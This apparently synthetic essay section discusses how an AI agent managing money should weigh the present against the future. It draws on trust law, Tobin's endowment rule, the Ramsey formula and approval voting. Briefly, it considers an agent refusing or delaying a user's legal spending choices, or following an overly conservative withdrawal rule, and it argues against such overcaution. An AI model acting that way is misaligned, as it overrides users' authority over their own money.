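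### Trusts and endowments

Trust law already limits whose time preferences a trustee may follow. Suppose a trust holds $1 million, pays its income to a widow for life, and then passes to her children. The trustee can buy bonds that pay 5% a year, or shares that pay 2% and rise in price by 3%. Inflation is 3%. The bonds give the widow $50,000 a year, but if she lives 25 more years, the $1 million her children receive will buy only what $478,000 buys today. The shares give her $20,000 in the first year, rising with inflation, and keep the fund's purchasing power intact for the children.

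The trustee must be impartial between the widow and her children. This duty doesn't set a discount rate, but it limits the reasons the trustee may use to choose one. Benthall and Shekman explain that the duty doesn't require equal treatment, but the trustee can't let self-interest or favouritism decide the balance, and should look to the purpose of the trust. If the trust's main purpose is to support the widow, a high income may be right. An AI trustee that discounted the children's money simply because it would arrive later would find its choice harder to defend.

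In 1974 the economist James Tobin argued that the trustees of university endowments, whom he called "the guardians of the future against the claims of the present", should spend only what the endowment can sustain for ever. If a university has $100 million and earns 4% after inflation, it can spend $4 million a year, rising with inflation. If it instead spends 5% of the fund each year, it starts with $5 million, but its annual spending, adjusted for inflation, falls below $4 million after 23 years.

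Tobin described trustees who follow this rule as having a pure time preference of zero. But in the Ramsey formula, a ρ of zero doesn't by itself lead to level spending. With a return of 4% and an η of 2, spending should grow by about 2% a year, so the university should start by spending only about $2 million. Tobin's rule also depends on a commitment to treat generations equally, even though later ones could gain more than earlier ones would lose.

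The endowment rule suits an institution that expects to last forever, but it would serve most retired people badly. A 65-year-old with $500,000 earning 4% could spend $20,000 a year without touching the capital, or about $32,000 a year until the age of 90. An agent that applied the endowment rule would leave this user about $12,000 a year less to spend, to preserve money they may not want to leave behind. Chatbots that recommend withdrawals of 4% or less come close to making this mistake.

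### Dividing the authority

No single authority suits every decision, and each has weaknesses even where it suits best.

| Decision | Who should decide | Reason for | Reason against |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to spend the user's own money | The user | Pays the cost and knows their own circumstances | May not pay attention, or may answer differently on payday |
| What rate to use if the user hasn't answered | The developer | Can test the agent before release | May profit from the choice, and may be wrong for millions of people |
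| What agents must disclose | The law | Binds competing developers equally | Slow to change, and often enforced only after harm |
| Serious harm to strangers | The law | Strangers can't consent or bargain | Future people can't vote, and governments change their minds |
| How to divide a trust or endowment over time | The founder, within trust law | Gave the money for a purpose | The purpose may become outdated |

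The developer's authority to set the default is easiest to justify when users can change it with little effort. But a default isn't enough to justify delaying or refusing a user's instructions. For that, the agent should have the user's advance agreement, as with the one-week delay on payday withdrawals.

If several users share an account, they must also settle whose rate applies. Benthall and Shekman describe a proposal by Prasad to use approval voting for high-level decisions about AI, with each person marking every option they can accept. If one member of a couple accepts rates from 1% to 4% and the other accepts rates from 3% to 7%, the agent could use a rate between 3% and 4%. Approval voting is simpler than combining their preferences mathematically, but it doesn't produce a rate both accept if their ranges don't overlap.

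It is harder to decide who should set the rate for harm that the law permits. If the ordinary heating system is legal, the user may choose it, and an agent that refused would put its developer's ethics above the user's authority over their own money. But the user gains $705 by ignoring the damage, which makes them a poor judge of how much it should count. The developer could require the agent to report the damage, discounted at a published social rate, and let the user decide whether to pay to avoid it.
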